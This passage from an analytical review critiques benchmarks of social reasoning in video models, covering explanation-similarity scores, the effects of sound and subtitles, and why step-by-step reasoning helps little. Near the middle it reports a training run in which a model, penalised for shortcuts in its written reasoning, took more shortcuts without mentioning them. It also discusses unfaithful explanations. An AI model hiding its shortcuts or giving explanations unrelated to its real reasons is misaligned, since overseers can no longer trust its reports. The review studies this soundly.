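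| LongVA, 0 | 58.3% | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 3.4 | 0.32 |
| LongVA, 16 | 55.7% | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 2.0 | 0.50 |

People answered 85.3% of the questions correctly. When given examples, Gemini wrote shorter traces, drew on external knowledge more often and cited types of evidence in a more human order. But the meaning of its traces did not get closer to that of the human traces, and its accuracy fell by nine points. *Social Genome* concludes that examples improve the structure of models' traces but not their meaning. This fits Gemini well, but LongVA showed the opposite pattern, and GPT-4o mainly used external knowledge more.

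Much of Gemini's gain in structure may come from writing shorter traces. When a model's trace is longer than the person's, the order score cannot exceed 2*m*/(*m* + *n*), where *m* is the person's number of steps and *n* is the model's, even if the model reproduces every human step in order. Assuming Gemini's traces were always longer than the human ones, they averaged about 9 steps without examples and 7.6 with 16 examples. The maximum scores were therefore roughly 0.60 and 0.68, and Gemini scored just over three quarters of the maximum in both cases. The researchers' prompt asked for five to ten steps, which partly explains the extra length.

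More seriously, poor explanations can score high on matched-step similarity. Video-ChatGPT, an older model, had the highest score when the prompt contained up to four examples, yet it answered at most 36% of the questions correctly, and trained raters judged none of its sampled traces valid. Short, general statements about the people in a clip may be enough to resemble some human step.

The same raters gave their highest scores to Gemini and GPT-4o. The published version of *Social Genome* adds that the similarity metrics correlated with human ratings, with an R² above 0.75 for Gemini. The metrics may therefore be useful for comparing traces from one model, even if they rank different models badly.

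In their traces, people often combined small cues into an interpretation, then used that interpretation as evidence for something else, while models tended to list cues side by side. This difference emerged from reading the traces, and the scores mostly don't reflect it. In one example, the human trace cites a brief lip movement that neither of the two models shown mentions. One of those models, LLaVA-Video, started from a false premise and reached the wrong answer.

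It is hard to say whether a similarity of 0.52 is low, because each question has only one human trace. Two people who agree on an answer can notice different things, so their traces might also score about 0.5. Two people did answer each question, and their answers agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A second human trace for a few hundred questions would show how similar two people's traces are.

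### Logical explanations of wrong answers

Kong and colleagues collected three human explanations per question, but for a smaller set, SIV-Bench-Hard, which has 200 questions on which models made the most errors. Three crowdworkers who had not worked on the original benchmark answered the questions and explained their choices. Six models also answered the questions and then explained each answer in under 50 words. A judge model was given the human explanations and rated each model's explanation from 1 to 5.

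| Model | Accuracy | Coherence | Relevance | Depth | Alignment with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.5% | 4.67 | 4.66 | 3.49 | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 4.65 | 4.58 | 3.26 | 3.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.0% | 4.65 | 4.57 | 3.41 | 3.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.3% | 4.55 | 4.48 | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.0% | 4.56 | 4.45 | 3.12 | 3.20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.5% | 4.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 2.89 |

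People answered correctly 74.4% of the time. The researchers chose questions that models got wrong, so the gap between people and models is larger than it would be on ordinary questions.

GPT-4o mini scored 4.56 for coherence while answering 71% of the questions incorrectly, so a coherent explanation is little reason to trust a model's answer. Every model scored lower for alignment with people than for coherence, but the alignment scores did not distinguish the models well either. Gemini 3 Pro was 16.5 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o mini, but its alignment score was only 0.1 higher.

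The alignment scores are low partly because models focused on secondary visual details where people focused on something like a long separation or a family bond. This happened in 40% to 54% of failures. GPT-5.1 also often declined to infer anything about people from their appearance, while the human annotators readily made such inferences.

The judge's instructions also affected the scores. The judge had to treat human reasoning as the standard even when the person had chosen the wrong answer, and it could see the name of the model it was rating. Each person was wrong about a quarter of the time, so some of the reference explanations probably supported different answers, and no model could agree fully with all of them.

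The alignment score of 3.3 therefore also lacks a human baseline, although Kong and colleagues had the data to estimate one. The judge could have rated each person's explanation against the other two. Their only figure for agreement between people, a kappa of 0.68, is for the original annotators' answers to questions on which the models had disagreed. If people's explanations also scored around 3.3 against each other, the models' explanations would already match human ones as well as human ones match each other.

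Kong and colleagues also trained a classifier on embeddings of the explanations to tell human ones from model ones. It was right 92.17% of the time, which they take as evidence that models reason differently from people. But the classifier could have relied on length, vocabulary or tone, since embeddings carry information about style. Rewriting all the explanations in one style before training the classifier would remove much of this problem.

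The reported 50% baseline may also be too low. Three people and six models each answering 200 questions produce 600 human and 1,200 model explanations. If the classifier saw all of them, always guessing "model" would be right 67% of the time.

### Does a right answer require human-like reasoning?

Models' explanations were more similar to human ones when the models answered correctly. The last column averages the two published similarity scores, weighted by each model's accuracy.

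| Model | Accuracy | Similarity when right | Similarity when wrong | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.5% | 0.527 | 0.494 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 0.572 | 0.506 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.0% | 0.541 | 0.498 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.3% | 0.537 | 0.504 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.0% | 0.571 | 0.513 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.5% | 0.535 | 0.474 | 0.49 |

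The difference is statistically significant for every model except Gemini 3 Pro. This correlation has a simpler explanation than the one Kong and colleagues give. They write that it proves social understanding "requires human-like inference", which a correlation cannot prove.

An explanation usually repeats the answer it defends. In the clip of the hiding child, a model that answers "to calm the child" will write about calming, as most people will, while one that answers "to play a game" will write about games. The first model's explanation will be closer to the human ones even if neither model used any of the reasons it gave. Question difficulty could produce the same pattern, because a clip with one obvious cue is easier to answer correctly and leaves less room for explanations to differ.

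The comparison between models also counts against the claim that human-like reasoning is necessary for success. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the six models, but its explanations for correct answers were the least human-like. GPT-4o mini's explanations were more human-like on average, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

A fairer test would compare each model's explanation only with those of people who chose the same option, after removing the sentences that state the conclusion. If correct answers still came with more human-like explanations, shared wording could not explain the pattern. This would still be only a correlation. To test whether human-like reasoning produces correct answers, researchers would have to change the reasoning and see whether accuracy changes.

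### Choosing an answer and explaining it

Explaining an answer may also be harder than choosing one. Wei, Ni and colleagues tested this in *MovieGraph-ToM* with about 65,000 questions on 30 feature films. For each question, a model received part of the script and up to five still frames. Some questions were multiple-choice, and others required an open-ended answer, often about why a character believed or did something.

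| Model | Single-choice accuracy | Harder multiple-choice accuracy | Open-ended score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.4% | 70.8% | 0.674 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 66.9% | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.8% | 35.4% | 0.664 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 84.6% | 26.9% | 0.622 |

No model's average open-ended score reached 0.7, the threshold for a correct answer. Wei and colleagues conclude that models often fail to explain answers they can correctly identify. This does not follow from the scores, because accuracy and the open-ended score are on different scales.

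The open-ended score is 0.7*J* + 0.3*R*, where *J* is a judge model's rating and *R* measures how many of the same words appear in the same order in the answer and a reference answer. A good explanation in different words might have an *R* of 0.2 and would need a *J* of 0.91 to pass. If *R* were also 0.2 for Gemini, its score of 0.674 would correspond to a judge rating of 0.88, which does not suggest poor explanations.

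The formats also used different questions, so the averages do not show that models failed to explain choices they had made correctly. The reference answers come from a map of each film's events, beliefs and causes, not from records of human reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the map, other models checked it, and a human expert or a specialised model settled disagreements.

Wei and colleagues also organised the questions into chains of follow-ups. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 0.892 on first questions to 0.760 on third-level ones, while its accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.3%. Wei and colleagues suggest that models reach the right conclusion without working through the intermediate steps. But third-level questions may have been easier to get right, since LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy also rose, from 50.2% to 84.5%.

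A paired test would avoid these problems. After each choice, the model would explain its answer, and people who didn't know whether the answer was right would assess the explanation. The share of correct choices with inadequate explanations would measure the gap directly.

### What readers find convincing

Another approach is to ask readers what they think of an explanation. *GazeCoT* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how gaze information affects a model's account of a scene. The system estimates where each person is looking, draws this on the image and adds a description of what is there. On a test of identifying what someone is looking at, the system raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 44.0% to 68.4%.

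GPT-4.1 then wrote notes on 11 short clips of parents and children playing, once with the gaze information and once without. Ten graduate students in early childhood education watched the clips and rated the notes out of 7, without knowing which system had written each one.

| Rating | With gaze | Without gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5.38 | 4.03 |
| Explainability | 5.45 | 4.73 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.24 | 4.26 |

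The experts found the notes with gaze information more explainable, and several said this was because they also use gaze to judge whether a parent and child are attending to the same thing. This is good evidence that citing familiar cues makes an explanation more convincing. The study varied the visual evidence, not whether the notes included reasoning, so it does not show that written reasoning has this effect.

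Accuracy may also have influenced the other ratings. It improved more than explainability did, and several experts said it was their main reason for trusting the system. One expert had more trust in the notes without gaze information because they seemed more detailed. Another saw little difference, saying that both systems gave "seemingly plausible explanations" for their conclusions while the models remained black boxes.

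### Convincing and human-like, but not faithful

That expert's remark is about faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects what produced the answer. Reader ratings can show whether the reasons make sense, and similarity scores can show whether people gave the same reasons, but neither measures faithfulness.

In an example from *Social Genome*, LongVA wrote that a woman's face looked dissatisfied and then that her tone suggested frustration. People might well cite her tone, but LongVA does not process sound, so its explanation cited evidence it did not have.

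The benchmark's scoring can make a model look more human-like when it invents the kind of evidence people use. Without examples in the prompt, LongVA shared an average of 0.52 vocal steps with the human trace, the highest score of any model, even though it did not receive the soundtrack. Gemini, the only model in the study that did, scored 0.44.

*Social Genome* acknowledges that people, too, may not fully capture in words why they reached a conclusion. This may be especially true of immediate judgements. Of the questions that people explained in a single step, 53% drew on external knowledge in that step. Models also did worse on questions with short human explanations, and Gemini's accuracy was 70% where these were shortest and 80% where they were longest. A brief human explanation may leave out much of what the person knew, so a model could match it without having that knowledge.

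Training can also make written reasoning less faithful. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

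That run did not involve social questions, but a similar problem could arise if developers reward models for giving explanations that resemble human ones. The explanations could become more human-like without becoming more faithful. For example, a model could learn to mention tone of voice and family ties because those reasons earn a reward, while still choosing its answers in another way.

A better check is to change the evidence, as in the version of the chocolate story where Ayla waves to Murat. If a model's explanation is that the man lowered his voice, researchers can mute the clip and ask again. They should also change something not mentioned in the explanation, such as the colour of his shirt, to see how often the answer changes for unrelated reasons. If muting the clip has no more effect than changing the shirt, his voice probably mattered less than the explanation implied. The model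 may still have used his voice, because his slow movements might have been enough to support the same answer. Removing both cues together would test this.

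## Why gains in text may not carry over to video

Step-by-step prompts raised GPT-4o's accuracy by more than 20 points on some text tests, but they changed no model's score on SIV-Bench by as much as one point. A simple formula helps to compare the possible reasons. It is an illustration, not a model anyone has fitted to data:

accuracy = *e* × *r* + (1 − *e*)/*k*

Here *e* is the share of questions for which the model receives the decisive evidence, *r* is its accuracy on those questions, and *k* is the number of answer options. Without the evidence, the model guesses. Suppose there are five options and reasoning raises *r* from 0.7 to 0.9.

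| Share of questions with evidence | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 55% | 10 |
| 0.5, falling to 0.4 with reasoning | 45% | 48% | 3 |

In the last row, some of the model's answers include a false statement about the clip, and the model then relies on that statement instead of the frames. If *e* fell to 0.36, the gain would disappear, even though the model had become much better at using its evidence.

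There are at least five reasons why reasoning might help less with video, and each makes a different prediction.

| Possible reason | Effect in the formula | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Lost evidence | *e* is low | Adding sound, subtitles or frames raises accuracy and makes reasoning more useful |
| Reliance on language | The model answers from the wording, whatever the clip shows | Removing the video hardly lowers the score |
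| Drifting reasoning | *e* falls as the model writes | Traces contain false claims about the clip, and later steps build on them |
| Missing social knowledge | *r* is low and stays low | The model still fails when a full description replaces the clip |
| Ambiguous questions | The answer key rejects some good answers | People disagree with one another and with the key |

### Sound, subtitles and missing frames

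Kong and colleagues tested how much SIV-Bench scores depend on sound and text. Many of the original clips have words on the screen, such as a "Buy and Sell" label. One altered version removes these words, and another adds English subtitles for the dialogue. The table shows the average change in score across all 12 models for these two versions, calculated from the published scores. The researchers tested the effect of removing sound on only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and report it as a relative change.

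| Change to the clip | Scene | State | Prediction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound removed | −0.35% | −2.44% | −2.33% | −1.40% |
| On-screen text removed | −0.5 points | −2.0 points | −1.5 points | −1.6 points |
| Dialogue subtitles added | +0.3 points | +0.4 points | +0.7 points | +0.6 points |

All 12 models did worse without the on-screen text. The losses were larger for feelings, intentions and predictions than for visible details, as we would expect if removing the text removed evidence. But the effects are small, and some of the loss may have other causes. A label can reveal what a scene is about, and the software that erases it may damage the picture underneath.

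A small effect from muting the clips could also mean either that few questions depend on sound or that Gemini makes little use of it. If a model ignores tone of voice, removing it won't change the model's answers, even when a person would find the tone decisive.

Sound mattered more in a test built from a video game. *SocialReasonBench* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has 532 questions about scenes from *Detroit: Become Human*, a game whose story depends on the player's choices. The game's script and chart of possible storylines supply most of the answers, including what would have happened if a character had acted differently. Without sound, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by about 6%, with the largest losses on questions about emotions and the causes of events. For example, a character may adopt a friendly posture while making a threat that can only be heard. Muting removes both the words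 and the tone, so the experiment cannot show which the model had used.

The same benchmark shows why we can learn little about lost evidence by comparing models. GPT-4o received 32 silent frames per clip, and Gemini 3 Pro received the whole video with sound. GPT-4o scored slightly higher on emotions (76.7% against 70.0%), although the difference is within sampling error. On changes in relationships, it scored far lower (55.3% against 83.0%). The game briefly displays an arrow when a relationship improves or worsens, and these arrows supply the answers to about 40% of the relationship questions. In a typical 85-second clip, GPT-4o saw one frame every 2.7 seconds, so it could have missed many of the arrows, a kind of evidence that doesn't exist in real social life.

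### The same events as video and as text

*EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test by replacing the video with a description. It uses recordings from cameras that people wore during everyday tasks. The questions are about the wearer's goal, their beliefs at a certain moment, and their next action. For instance, someone who has already checked the oil in a lawnmower probably does not believe that it needs more. GPT-4-Turbo answered the questions from either video frames or narration, a list of short sentences in which human annotators had described each action.

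Narration produced the best scores on beliefs and actions, but these were only a little above 50%, compared with 25% for chance. Four people who watched the video scored 70% on beliefs and 77% on actions. Both models and people did well on goals.

Models given narration had an unfair advantage because GPT-4-Turbo had written the correct answers from the narration of the same videos, so the narration's wording was close to the answers'. Longer narration also kept improving results in a way that longer video did not. When Li and colleagues supplied a longer stretch of video, the model still received the same number of frames, spaced further apart.

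With very little context, the result reversed, and the last frame was more useful than the last narrated action. In one clip, the wearer reaches for a pair of scissors, which nobody had written down. A description can also leave out evidence that is visible in the clip.

People did no better with the last 30 seconds of video than with the last five, so a few seconds usually contained the evidence they needed. Some of that evidence may be movement, since a clip can end just as the next action begins, and a person notices a hand starting to move. If the models missed the same evidence, either it was lost between the clip and the model's input, or it was in the input and the model failed to use it. The experiment does not distinguish between the two.

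In tests of general video, accuracy can depend a lot on how many frames a model is given. *Video-MME-v2* has 3,200 questions about 800 videos with an average length of 10.4 minutes, so 64 frames is about one every ten seconds and 512 is almost one a second. Going from 64 to 512 frames raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-397B, with thinking on, from 39.3% to 48.8% without subtitles and from 48.9% to 55.9% with them. Turning thinking on at 64 frames had added only 4.3 points without subtitles and 6.8 with them. But Qwen3.5-122B did slightly worse with 512 frames than with 64.

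*PerceptionComp* (2026) reports similar results on questions that require evidence from several moments of a video. OpenAI's o3 scored 34.0% with 16 frames and 43.5% with 50, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 27.0% with 16 and 34.8% with 64. Part of o3's gain could come from comparing scores on different sets of questions. The frame experiment was meant to use fewer than half of the benchmark's questions, but o3's 43.5% is the same as its score on the full benchmark.

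These results apply less to short social clips. Sampling 64 frames from an average SIV-Bench clip would give two frames per second, so few events would fall between frames, although a glance or a brief change of expression still could.

### Answering without watching

A model may also be given evidence that it doesn't need to answer correctly. Li, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *VEGAS*, trained models on Social-IQ 2.0 and measured how well they answered with different parts of the input. The table shows their accuracy as parts are added one at a time; chance is 25%.

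| Model | Options only | Question added | Video added | Subtitles added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 69.6% | 77.8% | 77.3% | 79.2% |
| VEGAS | 57.0% | 66.2% | 75.5% | 80.9% |
| VEGAS, all language-model weights trained | 30.5% | 47.5% | 73.7% | 76.4% |

Video-LLaVA answered 69.6% of the questions correctly when given only the answer options. Once it also had the question, adding the video lowered its accuracy by 0.43 points. Such results suggest that the questions require little visual reasoning. They also make any gain from reasoning hard to interpret, because a model that reasons for longer may simply compare the wording of the options more carefully.

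VEGAS selects the eight of 32 frames that best fit the question, and its training includes recognising emotions in faces and voices. Adding the video raised its accuracy by 9.28 points, instead of lowering it by 0.43, which Li and colleagues present as much better use of visual information. Most of the change comes from a lower score without the video. With the question and the video, VEGAS was still 1.8 points less accurate than Video-LLaVA. It became less dependent on the wording of the question and overtook Video-LLaVA once both had subtitles, but the 9.28 points overstate how much better it understood the clips.

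The wording reveals much less on SIV-Bench, where models scored close to chance without the video. Kong and colleagues tested five models this way. All five were right on the same 0.7% of questions, and at least four were right on 4.2%, compared with about 1% if the models had guessed independently with the same accuracy. The wording therefore reveals the answer to a few questions, but too few to affect the overall results.

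Two differences between the experiments probably account for this. Filtering removed many easily guessed questions from SIV-Bench. The models in the Social-IQ experiment, unlike those in the SIV-Bench experiment, had trained on their benchmark's questions, so they could learn how its annotators tend to phrase a correct answer.

Reliance on the wording can therefore explain weak or misleading effects of reasoning on Social-IQ 2.0, but not why step-by-step prompts had no effect on SIV-Bench.

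### Does thinking need subtitles?

Thinking helped Qwen3.5-122B more with subtitles than without. *Video-MME-v2* attributes this to current models relying too much on language when they reason, and says that thinking may add noise when there is no text to base it on.

The scoring accounts for some of the difference. The questions come in groups of four, and in many groups the score is the square of the share answered correctly. A second right answer adds 0.19 to such a group's score, while a third adds 0.31. The same improvement in accuracy therefore raises the score more when a model starts from a higher score, as it does with subtitles.

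Ordinary accuracy avoids this problem, and the formula from the start of this section makes a prediction about it. Subtracting chance from both sides gives

accuracy − 1/*k* = *e* × (*r* − 1/*k*)

If thinking changes only *r*, it should multiply a model's margin over chance by the same factor whether *e* is high or low. Subtitles raise *e*, so they would increase the gain in points but not the factor. The results in the table can be used to check this. They are for 64 frames and eight answer options, so chance accuracy is 12.5%.

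| Model | With subtitles, thinking off → on | Factor | Without subtitles, thinking off → on | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.1% → 48.9% | 1.23 | 35.0% → 39.3% | 1.19 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 39.2% → 45.1% | 1.22 | 29.5% → 33.0% | 1.21 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.5% → 40.3% | 1.21 | 26.0% → 28.9% | 1.21 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32.3% → 38.8% | 1.33 | 24.1% → 26.5% | 1.21 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 43.3% → 44.9% | 1.05 | 33.8% → 33.3% | 0.98 |
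| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.7% → 37.2% | 1.06 | 27.9% → 27.0% | 0.94 |
| KimiVL-16B | 37.3% → 32.4% | 0.80 | 32.3% → 27.3% | 0.75 |

For three of the four Qwen3.5 models, the two factors are almost the same. If subtitles supply evidence that the frames lack, that would explain these models' larger gains with subtitles without assuming that their reasoning works worse on pictures.

The Qwen3-VL models fit this explanation less well. Thinking helped slightly with subtitles and hurt slightly without them, and a change in *e* alone can't turn a gain into a loss. These losses are below one point, though, and could be due to chance. KimiVL's losses are too large to be due to chance, but they are about the same with and without subtitles, so a lack of text did not cause them. Qwen3-VL and KimiVL have separate thinking and non-thinking versions that were trained differently, so differences in their scores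 could come from the training as well as the written steps.

Social questions are only a small part of this benchmark, and its results do not show separately how thinking affects them. KimiVL's losses were somewhat larger on the hardest of the benchmark's three levels, which includes social interactions, film plots and physical reasoning.

### Steps that rest on a wrong observation

A text story states the facts a model needs, but in video the model has to extract them from what it sees. If a question requires four observations and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will get all four right only 66% of the time. Good reasoning can't correct these errors unless the model detects a contradiction and checks the video again.

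*PerceptionComp* examines where such chains go wrong by comparing the intermediate conclusions of Gemini 3 models with an expert's and recording the first incorrect step. One of its questions might require a model to find a certain object, follow it to a later moment and then say what is next to it.

| First wrong step | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 4 | 25% |
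| Later | 10% |

In 60% of the failures in the middle of the reasoning chain, the model had misjudged the relative positions of objects. It often chose an object that fitted the description but was in the wrong place, and the rest of its reasoning was consistent with that choice. This is good evidence that errors of perception carry through written reasoning, but it doesn't show that reasoning caused them, since a model that answers directly might misjudge the same positions without leaving a record.

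On *PerceptionComp*, Gemini 2.5 Flash became steadily more accurate as its thinking limit rose from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. Accuracy should have fallen if longer reasoning made models lose track of what the video shows. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL scored 0.2 points lower than the ordinary version at 8B, but 1.3 points higher at 30B and 4.2 points higher at 235B. The smallest model may make too many perception errors to benefit from connecting its observations.

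These questions suit written reasoning unusually well because they specify which facts to find and how to combine them. They are more like the belief-tracking stories than like a question about why a man bends down slowly. The results show that reasoning can help with video when a question has this structure, but not that it will help a model interpret a gesture.

Researchers could test for drift directly by asking a model a simple factual question about the clip, such as whether the man is holding something, before and after it reasons about his motives. If its answers were less accurate afterward, the reasoning would have overridden what the model had seen.

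### Bosses mistaken for colleagues

Results on SIV-Bench's relationship questions suggest a different explanation: models lack knowledge of how people in certain relationships behave. The benchmark uses the anthropologist Alan Fiske's division of relationships into four kinds: sharing within a close group, authority, equality and market exchange. When Kong and colleagues combined the answers of all the models, they found that models often mistook authority for equality, for example by taking a boss and an employee for coworkers.

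Random guessing would not produce this pattern, but several causes other than missing knowledge could. A boss and an employee work in the same office, wear similar clothes and talk about the same things. A single instruction, or who waits for whom to speak, may be all that distinguishes them from two colleagues. A model that failed to detect this cue would answer "colleagues" even if it had learned how bosses behave. The label is also partly right, since people do call their boss a colleague.

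Kong and colleagues describe four kinds of failure on these questions. Models chose a relationship that was present but less important, relied on the setting (for example, assuming that people in a classroom are teacher and student), ignored social conventions, or overlooked signs of age and role. Only the failure to apply conventions clearly concerns social knowledge. The list comes from reading examples, and there are no figures for how common each kind was.

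Other results suggest that models have considerable social knowledge but misapply it. On SIV-Bench, most models did better on questions about what would happen if something were different than on questions about what happens next. Kong and colleagues suggest that these hypothetical questions offer clearer cues for reasoning, and that models may have learned the relevant social common sense from text.

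Every question in *SocialReasonBench* includes a wrong answer based on real-world knowledge instead of events in the game, and Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often chose it. In one scene, the presence of a police helicopter makes a hostage-taker more agitated. When asked what would happen if the negotiator refused to withdraw it, GPT-4o chose an answer about the wind from its rotor blades, which draws on knowledge of real police operations. More reasoning could make this mistake more likely if it leads a model to rely more on how such situations usually go.

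Most models also scored lower on questions about causes and hypothetical outcomes than on questions about intentions and emotions. GPT-4o scored 85.1% on intentions and 50.0% on hypothetical outcomes, while people scored 93.2% and 88.0%. The harder questions are about consequences in a particular story, so general social knowledge is not enough to answer them fully.

A written description of the same clip that states who gives the orders would make missing knowledge easier to identify. A model that still answered "colleagues" would lack the knowledge needed to recognize the relationship, while one that switched to "boss and employee" would have had that knowledge but missed the cue in the video.

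### When several answers are reasonable

Some answers marked wrong in SIV-Bench may be acceptable. In one clip, a mother and son dance happily together, and the question is what would happen if one of them had more experience. The correct answer in the key is that the more experienced dancer would lead and adapt. Gemini 2.0 Flash's answer was that the less experienced one would hesitate and struggle to keep up. Kong and colleagues count this as a failure because the two get on so well, but people who get on well can also struggle to keep up. In another clip, a woman angrily asks a boy who has bullied her son whether he understands. The correct answer in the key is that she is warning him not to do it again, and the model's answer was that she wants to discourage defiance.

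This problem is especially likely with beliefs, because a person holds many at once. The correct answer in *EgoToM* is the belief that best explains what the camera wearer did next, but Li, Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that some of the other beliefs could be reasonable too. They suggest also scoring models by how closely their choices match the distribution of human answers, so that a model would get credit for spreading its choices across several answers when people do.

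But people can disagree about a clear question because some of them make mistakes. Five annotators answered the same 50 questions from *SocialReasonBench*, and all five agreed on only 26. Their individual accuracy ranged from 80% to 96%. If they had made mistakes independently, all five would have been right on about 51% of the questions, or 25 to 26 of them. The majority answer also matched the key on 49 of the 50. Scattered mistakes therefore explain the disagreement well, and a large group of truly ambiguous questions is unlikely. The annotators belonged to the research team, and one had played the game, so outsiders might agree less.

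Ambiguity also has a limited effect on the measured benefit of reasoning. Suppose that on 20% of the questions, better understanding does not make a model any more likely to choose the official answer. A true gain of 20 points would then appear as 16. For the gain to shrink below one point, more than 95% of the questions would have to be like this. Humans score 74% on the hardest SIV-Bench questions, which shows that the benchmark is not that ambiguous. Text tests also contain ambiguous questions and faulty answer keys, so this problem is not specific to video.

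### Which explanations fit SIV-Bench

The loss of evidence is not enough to explain the result on SIV-Bench. GPT-4o scored 58% there, 38 points above chance, and its score fell by 0.1 points with written steps. If those steps had raised *r* from 0.7 to 0.9, they would have multiplied the margin above chance by 1.4 and added 15 points, whatever the value of *e*. Even a rise from 0.9 to 0.95 would have added almost 3 points.

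Lost evidence could explain this only if GPT-4o lacked the evidence for about half the questions and already answered nearly all the others correctly. That is unlikely, since GPT-4o got about a fifth of ToMBench's questions wrong even when given the whole story. The text-only control rules out shortcuts in the wording as the main cause, and ambiguity would have hidden only part of a large gain.

Three explanations remain, and overall accuracy cannot distinguish between them. Writing out reasoning may not improve judgements about feelings, intentions and relationships, in video or in text. It may improve some answers but make others worse by introducing false claims about the clip. Or the prompt may have produced little reasoning, because it may also have included an instruction not to explain answers.

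The number of changed answers would help to show whether the prompt produced no reasoning or helped and harmed in equal measure. Few answers would have changed in the first case, while many would have changed in both directions in the second. The traces behind the new errors would then show whether the model had misread the clip or misjudged the people in it. Missing knowledge is harder to distinguish from missed cues, because both can lead to the same wrong answer and the same plausible explanation. GazeCoT improved the identification of what people are looking at by giving the model better visual evidence, which suggests that at least some failures of social understanding begin with visual perception.
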